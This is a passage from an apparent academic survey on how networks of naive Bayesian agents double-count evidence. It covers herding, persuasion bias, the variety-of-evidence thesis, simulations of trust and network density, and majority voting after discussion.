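The two agents that revised their trust were almost equally accurate, and neither was much more accurate than the agent with fixed trust. According to von Sydow and colleagues, in the earlier simulations in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018), agents using Olsson's model were slightly less accurate than those with fixed trust when the source was better than chance. In later network simulations by Hahn and colleagues, there was again little difference in accuracy.

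None of these agents could detect a source that was systematically wrong. Only the agent who knew the source's true reliability could use it, by believing the opposite of what it reported. Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't allow for such a source. Olsson's does, but an agent who starts by mildly trusting a source that is always wrong becomes more confident of the false claim as the source repeats it. The agent then trusts the source more because its next report fits that belief.

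The local method isn't the main cause of this failure. A source that is right 10% of the time when H is true gives positive reports exactly as often as a source that is right 90% of the time when H is false. An undecided listener can't tell these two situations apart from the reports alone, whatever method she uses. Starting with a neutral trust of 0.5 doesn't help in Olsson's model either, since she then learns nothing from the source.

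An agent using Olsson's model needs some independent idea of whether H is true. When Merdes and colleagues gave the agents the base rate as their prior, this agent did noticeably better than the others with sources that were usually wrong, though its errors remained large under many settings. If such an agent starts with a credence of 95% in H and hears the source deny it twice, her credence falls to 90% and her mean trust in the source falls from 67% to 43%. She then treats the source as more likely wrong than right, so a third denial raises her credence to 92%.

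This helps if H is true, but H will be false in one case out of twenty, and the agent will then treat a good source that correctly reports that H is false the same way. With very reliable sources and extreme base rates, the agent using Olsson's model did worse than the one with fixed trust. Merdes and colleagues found that the agent using Olsson's model could rely so heavily on its prior that it almost ignored the reports.

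### One instrument or two

In the cases discussed so far, two agreeing reports from one source have given a hypothesis less support than two from separate sources. Many philosophers of science have accepted a general version of this claim, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann showed that the thesis has exceptions when variety means using more than one instrument.

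In one of their examples, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%, and an effect occurs 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument for detecting the effect has a 20% chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive result 20% of the time. One positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 65%. A second positive result raises it to 77% if it comes from another instrument, but to 80% if it comes from the same one.

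This is because a broken instrument of this sort seldom gives a positive result, so two in a row are a good sign that it works. The probability that the single instrument works rises from 20% to 38% after the first positive result and to 76% after the second. With one positive result from each of two instruments, the probability that at least one works is 67%. In either case, one working instrument is enough to establish that the effect occurred. An agent who treated the single instrument's two results as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios would put the probability of the effect at 78%, which for once is too low.

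The general condition for one instrument to be better than two is

2(1 − a)(1 − R) > 1

This is the same as requiring the odds that the instrument works, R/(1 − R), to be less than 1 − 2a. Two instruments are therefore always better if each has at least a 50% chance of working, or if a broken one gives a positive result at least half the time. The tenant's kit meets both conditions, so a second kit would have given her more information.

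When one instrument tests for two different effects, a second positive result can count against the hypothesis. Suppose a disease has two uncommon signs, each found independently in 30% of patients and 5% of other people. A scanner has an 80% chance of working, and a broken one shows any sign it looks for 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has it. If the initial probability of disease is 50%, detecting the first sign raises it to 66%, but detecting the second as well lowers it to 59%. This is because a broken scanner is more likely to show both signs than a patient with the disease is to have them, so the second positive result reduces the probability that the scanner works to 19%.

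These exceptions depend on how unreliable sources behave. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the randomiser with a source that is systematically biased, so that it always gives the same report whatever the truth. Such an instrument would repeat its first result in any case, so the repetition is no sign that it works. Applied to Bovens and Hartmann's example, with a 20% chance that a broken instrument is stuck on "positive", the change has this effect:

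| How a broken instrument behaves | One positive result | Two from one instrument | Two from separate instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random each time | 65% | 80% | 77% |
| Always gives the same answer | 65% | 65% | 77% |

The model in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes 2023) again has exceptions to the thesis. In this model, reliable sources sometimes make mistakes, and biased sources give positive reports more often than reliable ones whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive reports from one source therefore suggest that it is biased. By their formula, this is an advantage only if a positive report from a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio than one from a reliable source. That is a strange sort of unreliability, so these exceptions threaten the thesis less than those of Bovens and Hartmann.

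Claveau also allowed sources to be partly independent, as when two instruments share a component, and found new cases in which more independence meant less support. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) traced these cases to Claveau's measure of independence, which sometimes produces negative probabilities. In models with only two kinds of source, varying independence on a similar measure also changes how likely each source is to be reliable, so other things are no longer equal.

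Landes proposed a simpler measure that, in effect, gives two sources some chance of being fully independent and otherwise treats them as a single source. With this measure, partial independence creates no new exceptions in any of the three models, though the exceptions from Bovens and Hartmann and from Osimani and Landes remain. Landes proved this only for two reports but expects it to hold for more.

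## Mathematical results on naive learning in networks

When naive agents listen to one another, the opinions they pass on already contain double-counted evidence. Olsson and his colleagues study the long-run effect by simulation, while economists have mostly simplified the network enough to prove theorems about it. In most of the economists' models, agents correctly judge how reliable a neighbour's own evidence is, so any error comes from treating opinions as independent.

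### People who speak in turn

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, imagine an endless line of people who each state their credence in a hypothesis H once, in turn. Everyone starts at 50%. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees, and hears the exact credence of everyone who spoke before her. The signals are conditionally independent and can have any strength, from worthless to almost conclusive.

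A naive speaker knows that earlier speakers used their own signals but overlooks that they also learned from each other. Eyster and Rabin describe this as a failure to think the matter through rather than a firm belief that earlier speakers ignored what they heard.

Write s1, s2 and so on for the log-odds that each private signal supports, and a1, a2 and so on for the log-odds that each speaker announces. A naive speaker adds everything she hears to her own signal:

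a1 = s1

a2 = s2 + a1 = s2 + s1

a3 = s3 + a2 + a1 = s3 + s2 + 2·s1

a4 = s4 + a3 + a2 + a1 = s4 + s3 + 2·s2 + 4·s1

The second speaker makes no mistake, because the first had nobody to learn from. The third counts the first signal twice, once in the first speaker's opinion and once in the second's. The fifth counts it eight times. In general, speaker t gives the first signal a weight of 2^(t − 2), while all the weights together add up to 2^(t − 1). From the second speaker on, the first signal therefore always carries half the total weight. The second signal carries a quarter from the third speaker on, the third signal an eighth from the fourth speaker on, and so on. (The paper's introduction gives weights twice as high, but this is a slip, and the derivation has the right ones.)

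A rational speaker would add her own signal to the last opinion she heard and ignore the earlier ones, because the last opinion already contains them.

In the table, the first two people each happen to get a signal of 3 to 1 in favour of H, and everyone after them gets a signal of 3 to 1 against it.

| Speaker | Own signal | Correct credence in H | Naive credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 75% | 75% |
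| 2 | For | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | Against | 75% | 90% |
| 4 | Against | 50% | 98.8% |
| 5 | Against | 25% | 99.98% |
| 6 | Against | 10% | over 99.9999% |

If the first signal had favoured H and all the later ones had been equally strong evidence against it, every speaker after the first would have ended at exactly 50%, however many there were.

### Certainty about a falsehood

Eyster and Rabin prove that even an infinitely long line of speakers need not correct for unlucky signals like these. If H is false, then for any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a positive probability that every speaker in the line will exceed that level of confidence in H.

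Let R be the log-odds of the chosen level, and let P be the total log-odds that a speaker hears from the people before her. She announces P plus her own signal s. The next speaker hears those same announcements plus hers, for a total of 2P + s.

1. With positive probability, the first signal is so misleading that the second speaker hears at least 3R.
2. If the second speaker's signal opposes H by less than 2R, the third hears more than 2 × 3R − 2R, or 4R. If the third speaker's signal opposes H by less than 3R, the fourth hears more than 5R, and so on.
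3. Speaker t thus hears more than (t + 1)R, or at least 3R if she is the second, and stays above R unless her own signal opposes H by at least tR.
4. The chance that she has such a strong signal is at most a constant divided by t². These chances shrink so fast that their sum is finite, which leaves a positive probability that nobody in the line ever has one.

Strong contrary evidence sometimes appears, but the strength needed to overturn the consensus keeps rising, so the evidence may never be enough.

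A second theorem rules out lasting doubt. It holds that the speakers' credences converge to 0 or 1 with probability 1. Dividing speaker t's log-odds by 2^(t − 1) gives a quantity that converges to

½·s1 + ¼·s2 + ⅛·s3 + …

If this sum is positive, the undivided log-odds grow without limit and everyone becomes certain of H. If it is negative, everyone becomes certain that H is false. The argument fails only if the sum is exactly zero. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found a gap in the original proof here. The proof showed that the partial sums are eventually never zero, but nonzero numbers can still converge to zero. She showed that the theorem still holds. The first signal has a continuous distribution and is independent of the rest, so the probability that it exactly cancels them is zero.

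Eyster and Rabin also ran simulations with signals that were correct 75% of the time. Lines of naive agents became certain of the falsehood in about 11% of runs. The tenth speaker's credence in the truth was 5% or less in 11% of runs with naive agents, compared with 0.2% of runs with rational ones.

A Bayesian who understands where her evidence comes from can't often be confidently wrong, whatever network she is in. Evidence that raises her belief in a claim from 50% to 99% or more must be at least 99 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the claim is false, her chance of getting such evidence is therefore at most 1/99.

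Whether the naive speakers benefit from listening depends on how errors are penalized. If the penalty is the squared distance between an agent's credence and the truth, late speakers in the simulated line have an average penalty of about 1/9. Their penalty would be 1/6 if they relied only on their own signals, so listening helps. But if the penalty is the fourth power of the distance, the naive speakers do worse than someone who ignores all evidence and stays at 50%, whose penalty is only 1/16.

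Moderate confidence among naive speakers can be evidence against the view they hold. Suppose many naive speakers in a row are each between 90% and 99% sure of H. Each heard many confident opinions, so she would have been more than 99% sure if her own signal had not been strongly against H. After enough such speakers, H is more likely false than true.

New evidence doesn't necessarily correct the group's beliefs either. In another version, three people take turns indefinitely and receive a new signal on each of their turns. Any of them could learn the truth with certainty by ignoring the other two. They remember their own past opinions and don't count those again, so the weights grow more slowly, by a factor that approaches 1.618 instead of 2. This growth is still fast enough that, with positive probability, all three become certain of a falsehood.

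These results depend on speakers hearing more than one predecessor. If each person hears only the one immediately before her, naive and rational speakers behave identically. Naive speakers are wrong about where the opinion came from, but they count every signal exactly once.

They also depend on hearing exact credences. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that people who see only each other's choices can settle on the wrong option even if they are fully rational. Suppose that people choose between two options in turn, and that each has a signal that is right 75% of the time. If the first two make the same choice, the third should follow them whatever her own signal, and so should everyone after her. If undecided people toss a coin, 19% of groups end up on the wrong option. A rational newcomer knows that a long run of identical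 choices reflects only the first few signals, so before considering her own signal she is 81% sure that the popular option is better. In this setting, naive agents make the same choices as rational ones but become increasingly overconfident.

### Opinions that a listener should subtract

In a line, a rational speaker can simply ignore the older opinions. Other networks require something stranger. Suppose that agent 1 tells agents 2 and 3 her opinion. They don't hear each other, and both then speak to agent 4. Their opinions are:

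a2 = s2 + a1

a3 = s3 + a1

If agent 4 adds the two together, she counts agent 1's opinion twice. If she has also heard agent 1, she can correct this exactly:

a4 = s4 + a2 + a3 − a1

The more confident agent 1 is of H, the less confident agent 4 should be, if the other two opinions are held fixed. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, call this anti-imitation. They call the four-person arrangement a diamond, or a shield if agent 4 also hears agent 1. In a diamond, agent 4 has to estimate how much of the two opinions came from agent 1, much as the listener in the storm example had to work out what forecast both friends had read. A naive agent who hears all three opinions adds them up and counts s1 three times.

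Suppose that agent 1 is 83% sure of H, or 5 to 1, and agents 2 and 3 are each 67% sure, or 2 to 1. Agents 2 and 3 were each at 5 to 1 after hearing agent 1, so each must also have had a signal of 5 to 2 against H. If agent 4 hears all three and has no evidence of her own, her odds should be 2 × 2 / 5, or 4 to 5, a credence of 44%. She should think H more likely false than true, even though everyone she has heard thinks it more likely true. A naive agent would multiply all three odds and be 95% sure of H.

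Eyster and Rabin prove that, when agents can recover all the relevant evidence from the opinions they hear, some rational agent must anti-imitate if and only if the network contains a shield. The line contains no shields, because each speaker has heard everyone who spoke before. Shields do appear when people speak two or three at a time. Suppose three people speak at once, then three more speak after hearing them, and all six say they are 60% sure of H. The first three opinions alone should have made the second three 77% sure, so each of the second three must have had evidence against H. A newcomer who hears all six should therefore be only 23% sure of H (the paper puts it at 25%, but the odds are 8 to 27).

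The published version, *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful*, adds that rational people imitate, on net, at most one person in any connected group. Agent 4 imitates two people and goes against one, so it imitates one person on net.

Anti-imitation can look perverse in everyday cases. A tourist sees locals queuing outside a café and forms a good opinion of it. She later learns that the local newspaper gave the café its top rating. If the review is better than she would have guessed from the queue, it should lower her opinion, because it suggests that the locals were following the newspaper and that their own experience was less favourable than she had thought.

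Probably few people reason like this. Eyster and Rabin therefore ask what happens if nobody anti-imitates and everyone neglects redundancy at least slightly. Their condition is that whenever a certain number of a listener's most recent predecessors all raise their log-odds by some amount, she raises hers by at least a fixed percentage more than that amount. Even when signals can be arbitrarily strong, a group that meets this condition becomes certain of a falsehood with positive probability. A listener who treats the last hundred speakers as two independent sources meets the condition, so the theorem covers people who are much less naive than those in the original line. It even covers people who give their own signals far too much weight.

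The same paper applies the idea to medicine. Doctors see what earlier doctors prescribed, but not whether the patients recovered. A good medicine cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. A doctor whose first patient recovers should switch to another medicine after six later failures, since 2 × (8/9)^6 is just below 1. Suppose a new doctor sees that one doctor adopted a medicine and 31 later doctors kept using it. She should still give it up after six failures of her own, because the other 31 may only have imitated the first. A naive doctor treats the 32 doctors as evidence of 32 recoveries and gives up only after 189 failures.

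If each doctor sees very few patients, the first medicine to coincide with a recovery stays in use forever. If only 5% of medicines are good, that medicine is a bad one 90% of the time. Eyster and Rabin have in mind the use of mercury against syphilis, which lasted for more than 400 years, although they concede that it is still surprisingly hard to establish whether mercury did more harm than good.

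### Averaging the same opinions again and again

When opinions travel in both directions, a person can hear her own opinion come back to her, as Anna did from Ben. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call the failure to allow for such repetition "persuasion bias". They show that this bias makes a person's influence on a group depend on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is.

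The agents in this model each start with an independent estimate of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. In the first round, each agent averages her own estimate with those of her neighbours, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which is what Bayes' rule requires if the errors are normally distributed. In every later round, the agents mistakenly keep using the same weights, as though their neighbours' revised opinions were new evidence. Economists call this older rule of repeated averaging the DeGroot model, after the statistician Morris DeGroot.

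A small star network has one person at the centre and four others who talk only to her. Each person gives equal weight to her own opinion and to each one she hears. The person at the centre starts with an estimate of 30 degrees, and the others each start with 20. All five estimates are equally precise, so the correct combined estimate is 22 degrees.

| Round | Centre | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
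| Start | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 25 |
| 2 | 24.40 | 23.50 |
| 3 | 23.68 | 23.95 |
| Limit | 23.85 | 23.85 |

After one round, the person at the centre of the network has the right answer because she has heard everybody once. Her answer then becomes wrong because she listens again to people who have just moved towards her first guess.

The limit follows from each person's influence, the share of her initial estimate in the final consensus. A person's influence is the sum of her listeners' influences (including her own), each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives her. Write c for the centre's influence and e for that of each of the others:

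c = c/5 + 4 × e/2

e = c/5 + e/2

c + 4e = 1

The solution is c = 5/13 and e = 2/13, or about 38% and 15%. The influences form an eigenvector of the matrix of weights. When links run both ways and everyone weights her sources equally, as here, a person's influence is proportional to the number of sources she has. The centre has five, counting herself, and each of the others has two. Not every network reaches a consensus. If nobody in the star counted her own opinion, the centre and the others would swap estimates for ever.

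Golub and Jackson (2010) prove in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that, as such a group grows, its consensus converges to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. They assume that the initial estimates are independent, correct on average and never more precise than some fixed limit.

The proof resembles the reasoning behind Clemen and Winkler's formula. The consensus is an average of the initial estimates, weighted by each person's influence. If the estimates all have the same error variance, the variance of the consensus is that variance multiplied by the sum of the squared influences. The influences add up to 1, so the sum of their squares can't exceed the largest influence. The variance of the consensus therefore shrinks to zero if the largest influence does. Otherwise, one person's error always makes up part of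 the consensus.

A star fails this test at any size. With n people around the centre, the central person's influence is (n + 1)/(3n + 1), which approaches one third as n grows. The error of a very large star has about a ninth of the variance of a single estimate, so the consensus of millions of people connected through one centre is no more accurate than the average of nine independent estimates. If everyone instead has the same number of neighbours, all influences are equal and the consensus is the plain average of the initial estimates. The agents still count the same information many times, but they count everyone's equally often, so the repetition does not make the consensus less accurate.

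Golub and Jackson show that learning fails if everyone in a growing society keeps giving at least a fixed share of attention, directly or through others, to some group of limited size. They contrast their condition with a theorem of DeMarzo and colleagues about groups of a fixed size, whose consensus uses the available information optimally only if the weights members give one another satisfy an exact equality. Few real networks would satisfy that equality, but a large society can come very close to the truth without it.

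DeMarzo and colleagues also show that when people discuss many issues, persuasion bias makes their opinions converge to a single left-right spectrum. This happens because the network determines how quickly each pattern of disagreement fades, whatever the issue. The same pattern therefore lasts longest on every issue, so someone's position on one issue comes to predict her position on the others.

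### Agents who also say how sure they are

Multiplying odds, as the Upco rule does, can make a group more extreme than its most extreme member, which averaging can't do. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan (2018), in *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, study a network in which each person starts with one private signal and then hears her neighbours' full beliefs in every round. She combines them with her own by Bayes' rule, as though each rested on separate evidence.

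Their central idea is to count copies of signals. In each round, every agent passes on all the copies she holds and discards none. After t rounds, the number of copies of Anna's signal that Ben holds equals the number of t-step routes from Anna to Ben, where staying in place counts as a step. Over many rounds, the relative number of copies of each agent's signal converges to her eigenvector centrality, which measures how well connected she is, taking into account how well connected her neighbours are.

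In the star of five, the centre has a centrality of 2 and the others have 1 each. Suppose the centre has evidence of 27 to 1 for H and each of the others has evidence of 3 to 1 against it. Multiplying the five likelihood ratios gives odds of 1 to 3, so the correct credence in H is 25%.

| Round | Centre's credence in H | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 90% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 75% |
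| 3 | 99.9994% | 99.98% |

The centre is again correct after one round and wrong after two. With logarithms to base 3, her signal is worth 3 units for H, and each of the other four signals is worth 1 unit against it. The correct total is 3 − 4, or −1, but weighting by centrality doubles the value of her signal and gives 2 × 3 − 4, or +2. This total is positive, so everyone eventually becomes certain of H.

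With more than two possibilities, agents come to believe the value that maximises the weighted likelihood, which is the product of everyone's likelihoods, each raised to the power of that agent's centrality. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan prove that the group reaches a consensus when the weighted likelihood has a unique maximum and a few further conditions hold. For a quantity on a continuous scale, the theorem requires that the likelihoods be continuous and bounded, and that the weighted likelihood stay clearly below its maximum everywhere outside some limited region. For an infinite list of separate values, they found that a unique maximum is not enough to guarantee consensus.

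If the quantity is continuous and the beliefs follow normal distributions, the consensus is a weighted average of the initial estimates, with each weight proportional to the agent's centrality multiplied by the precision of her signal. An agent with half the centrality of another therefore has equal influence if her signal is twice as precise. In either case the agents end up certain.

Whether people become certain of a wrong answer depends on the network. If five people sit in a circle and each hears the two beside her, they all have the same centrality, so they become certain of whichever side the combined evidence supports. When each has a signal that is right 75% of the time, that side is wrong in about 10% of cases. A perfect reasoner with the same five signals would always favour the same side as the circle, but after a three-to-two split she would be only 75% sure.

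A large star also does much better than it does with averaging. With n people around the centre, the person at the centre has √n times the centrality of each of the others. If there are a hundred others, she has ten times as much weight as each of them but only 9% of the total, and her share shrinks towards zero as the star grows. The star does better because people can communicate their confidence. After one round, the central person's opinion contains everybody's evidence, and she expresses it with corresponding certainty, so it far outweighs the first opinion she gave them, whereas with averaging her second message has no more weight than her first.

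Communicating confidence also changes who should hear some news first. In *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, most people start with no opinion. A person's influence depends on how many of the uninformed hear the news first from her, and the well-connected among them count for more. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan note that, in such a model, much information is lost if the first people to know about a new technology are all close to each other. In their own model, where people communicate their confidence, this clustering does no damage because only centrality and the quality of the signals matter.

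### Why more links can mean more errors

The line in which everyone hears all earlier speakers is an extreme case. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, keep Eyster and Rabin's naive speakers but let each hear only some of the earlier ones. They prove that the group is sure to learn the truth only if no single speaker has too much influence, which they measure by counting routes through the network. Almost all common models of social networks violate this condition because early speakers reach so many later ones. For normally distributed signals, they also calculate the exact probability that the group becomes certain of a falsehood.

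In a simple case, every link has the same strength q, so a speaker adds q times the log-odds of each predecessor to her own signal. Setting q to 1 gives the original line. A lower q represents a sparser network, in which people hear less from each predecessor. Among the predecessors' signals, each has 1 + q times the weight of the next. The first signal's share of the total weight is q/(1 + q). An infinitely long line chooses the right side exactly as often as 1 + 2/q people who combine their signals correctly. The last column of the table assumes that a single signal is correct 75% of the time.

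| Strength of each link | Share of the first signal | Equivalent number of independent signals | Chance of certainty about a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 6.6% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 9 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 21 | 0.1% |

An unlimited number of naive people who each hear everyone before them are only as reliable as three people who combine their evidence properly. Weak links help because early speakers rely mainly on their own signals, so more independent evidence accumulates before the consensus becomes too strong to shift. Sparse networks don't have this advantage for rational agents. Dasaratha and He also ran an experiment in which learning from others improved people's accuracy more on sparse networks than on dense ones.

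Similarly, when a society is divided into two groups, the less they listen to each other, the less likely the society is to become certain of a falsehood. However, if people see only each other's choices and the early signals in the two groups point in opposite directions, the groups can disagree forever, even if their members see unlimited numbers of people from the other group.

In all these models with a fixed truth, whether double counting is harmful depends on how evenly the network repeats people's evidence. Long lines and averaging stars are unreliable because one person keeps a substantial share of the total weight however large the group becomes. In a circle, or in a large star whose members communicate their confidence, no one keeps such a share, so the group's best guess is reliable if it has enough signals. Naive Bayesian agents still become too certain in all of these networks.

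### When the truth itself changes

Even this reassurance fails if the value the agents are estimating changes over time. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, give the example of farmers who judge the demand for a crop partly by how much their neighbours invest in it. In their model, the true value drifts at random in every period, and each agent gets a new signal of it and sees her neighbours' recent estimates. Those estimates contain older information, which is partly out of date and may be common to several neighbours.

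A simpler example, in which the true value is fixed at 20, shows the difficulty. One well-informed source publishes an estimate of 30, and many newspapers combine it with their own research, giving the two equal weight. If the errors in the newspapers' research average out, the mean of their estimates is 25. Even a perfectly rational reader can't improve on this by reading more newspapers, because they all contain the source's error in the same proportion.

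Now suppose that half the newspapers have done better research and give it a weight of 80%, while the others give theirs only 40%. The first group's estimates average 22 and the second group's 26. A reader who knows the weights can cancel the source's error by taking 1.5 times the first average and subtracting half the second:

1.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 26 = 20

The less careful newspapers help her only because she subtracts their estimates, which is another example of anti-imitation. A naive reader who averages all the newspapers gets 24.

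In the full model, shared old information has the same role as the source. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that rational agents in large random networks can do almost as well as possible if each has many neighbours whose signals differ in quality. If everyone's signals are equally good, even rational agents may fall far short of this. Improving everyone's signals can therefore make the group less accurate if it removes the differences in quality.

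Naive agents can't use those differences, because they don't consider what their neighbours' estimates have in common. Dasaratha and colleagues find that under the standard naive rules, essentially every agent falls short of the accuracy that good use of the information would allow, even in networks where rational agents would reach it. In a fixed, finite network, some other set of rules would make at least one agent more accurate than the naive rules do, and no agent less accurate.

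## How accurate groups of naive Bayesian agents become

To prove theorems about naive groups, economists usually leave out much of what happens in real groups, where people keep collecting evidence while they talk, stay silent when unsure and change their minds about whom to trust. Simulations can include all of these behaviors at once. Their results depend partly on how accuracy is defined, because communication can make the members of a group more accurate but their combined judgment less accurate.

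### Individual and collective error

Suppose that a hypothesis is true and that three agents have credences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in it. The truth counts as 1, so their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The group's average credence is 0.6, so its collective squared error is 0.16. The difference between the average error and the collective error, 0.06, is the variance of the three credences.

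The same relation holds for any group:

collective squared error = average individual squared error − variance

To see why, write x for one agent's credence, m for the group's average and t for the truth. The agent's error, x − t, equals (x − m) + (m − t), and its square is

(x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t)

Averaging over the group turns the first term into the variance and leaves the second, the collective error, unchanged. The last term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. Hahn uses this identity, known as the diversity prediction theorem, because communication changes both how accurate people are and how much they differ. In the table, the three agents all settle on 0.58 after talking.

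| | Credences | Average individual error | Variance | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| After talking | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.176 | 0 | 0.176 |

The average member has become more accurate, but the group has become less accurate. More disagreement does not always make a group more accurate. If the third agent had moved from 0.3 to 0, the variance would have risen to 0.14 and the collective error to 0.25.

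In *The Kind of Group You Want to Belong to*, Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015) use such equations to look for network structures that improve individual accuracy without removing too much diversity. In their experiments with people, a small-world network did better than one that linked everyone to everyone else. A small-world network has relatively few links, but only a few steps separate any two members.

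### What more links do

Angere and Olsson used Laputa to study how accuracy changes with a network's density, the share of possible one-way links that it contains. Their groups of 25 agents inquired and communicated for 25 steps. The agents' starting credences had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so about a quarter began below 0.4. Inquiry was on average 55% accurate in one set of simulations and 75% in another. Each agent's initial mean trust in a source, including her own inquiry, was between 0.5 and 1.

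Angere and Olsson measured accuracy by V-value and by how often a majority of the group believed the truth at the end. V-value, a measure from Goldman's work, is here the average rise in the agents' credence in the truth. By both measures, groups did worse with more communication, whether their inquiry was good or poor. Groups that never communicated had a V-value about five times as high as groups with every possible link. Raising the threshold for speaking made no difference.

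Their explanation is that a dense network is more sensitive to its members' first guesses. If most agents start with a credence in p slightly below 0.5, each agent hears "not p" from many others, which can lead her to distrust her own inquiry. For example, suppose other people's messages have pushed an agent's credence in the truth down to 5%. She has the trust density 2r for her own inquiry, and her next three results are all correct.

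| Correct results so far | Credence in the truth | Mean trust in her own inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 67% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 52% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 43% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 37% |

After two results she thinks her inquiry is more often wrong than right, so the third correct result makes her less confident of the truth.

The rules against repeating old news reversed the effect on V-value. Under New Inquiry, which counts only an agent's own new results, adding links never lowered the V-value. Under New Evidence, which also counts what others tell the agent, medium-density networks did best if agents spoke only when nearly certain. Olsson and Vallinder had also found, in *Norms of assertion and communication in social networks* (2013), that speaking only when certain is best in the long run, though a lower threshold works better in less idealised cases.

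The majority gained much less from these rules. Under both, it was still best not to communicate, except when the threshold was very high, where a few links helped slightly. Angere and Olsson count this against deliberative democracy, whose supporters expect discussion before a vote to improve the result.

Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, compared a wide range of network shapes, using agents who all started undecided. They measured collective competence, or how likely the agents are to converge on the truth after deliberating. Two features of the networks, average degree (the average number of links per agent) and clustering (the extent to which an agent's contacts are also linked to each other), accounted for 96% of the variation in competence. When either was higher, groups were less competent, and all or part of a network was more likely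 to lock into a false opinion.

Clustering probably reduces accuracy because it gives evidence more short routes to the same listener. If Anna talks to Ben and Carol, and they also talk to each other, Carol can hear about Anna's result from Anna and again from Ben. In a network without such triangles, the same evidence would have to travel further to reach Carol a second time. Hahn replotted the data from this study and found that the shape of the network still affected accuracy among networks with equal numbers of agents and links.

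The 96% refers to differences between networks. Every network in the study contained agents who treated their sources as independent, so the figure can't show how much more accurate the groups would have been without that assumption.

### Voters who talk before they vote

In 1785 Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be far more reliable than a single voter. If thirteen people vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. In *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018) studied what happens to this advantage when voters talk to each other before voting.

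They borrow an example from Grofman, Owen and Feld in which every voter is right 60% of the time but has a 20% chance of simply copying an opinion leader, who is no better than anyone else. If the leader is wrong, each of the others votes correctly only 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of the time, and a large electorate will almost certainly choose the wrong option. It will therefore be right only as often as the leader, 60% of the time. (Hahn and colleagues say this holds for groups of any size, but a group of 101 would still be right about 72% of the time.)

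Voters needn't be completely independent for the majority to have an advantage. Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority is more accurate than the average voter if the average probability that two voters are both right is below

p − (n / (n − 1)) × (p − 0.25)(1 − p) / p

where n is the number of voters and p is their average accuracy. The guarantee allows for very little dependence when p is low. In a huge electorate with p = 0.6, two independent voters are both right 36% of the time, and the threshold is 36.7%. Above it a majority may still do well, but the theorem no longer ensures that it will.

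Hahn and colleagues simulated small-world societies of 4 to 100 agents in Olsson's model. Each agent started undecided and voted after 50 steps for whichever answer she thought more likely. At each step she had a 20% chance of getting a result from inquiry and, if she was more than 80% sure, a 50% chance of communicating. Results from inquiry were 55%, 66% or 75% accurate. Hahn and colleagues compared each agent with a "shadow" who received the same results but never communicated, and they used this comparison again in *Knowledge through social networks*.

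Communication made individual voters more accurate than their shadows. Majorities were still more accurate than individuals, but by much less in the communicating societies. With 55% accurate evidence, the majority in the largest communicating societies was right almost 20 percentage points less often than the majority of their shadows. The loss can be this large because majorities of shadows are so accurate. A shadow who gets about ten results in 50 steps, each 55% accurate, is right about 62% of the time, but a majority of a hundred shadows would be right about 99% of the time.

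When Hahn and colleagues swapped the chances of inquiring and communicating, so that agents inquired more often than they communicated, individuals became more accurate and the majority regained more of its advantage. They also found virtually no difference between agents who revised their trust and agents who gave every source a fixed trust of 0.66. The loss of majority accuracy in these societies therefore didn't depend on agents coming to distrust their own inquiry, contrary to what Angere and Olsson's explanation would suggest.

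Communication lowered average credence in the truth in Angere and Olsson's groups but made individual voters more accurate in Hahn and colleagues' study. Angere and Olsson gave their agents scattered starting opinions and studied networks up to the maximum density, while Hahn and colleagues' voters all started at 50% in sparser networks. The two teams also measured individual accuracy differently. Any of these differences might help explain the conflicting results, but comparing the two studies can't show which does.

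### Closer to the evidence, and sometimes past it

A group can be confident because it has a lot of evidence or because it has counted a little evidence many times. To tell these apart, Hahn compares sample runs of Olsson's model with an ideal agent, who receives every piece of evidence in the network once and weights it by its true reliability. She also includes shadow agents who don't communicate.

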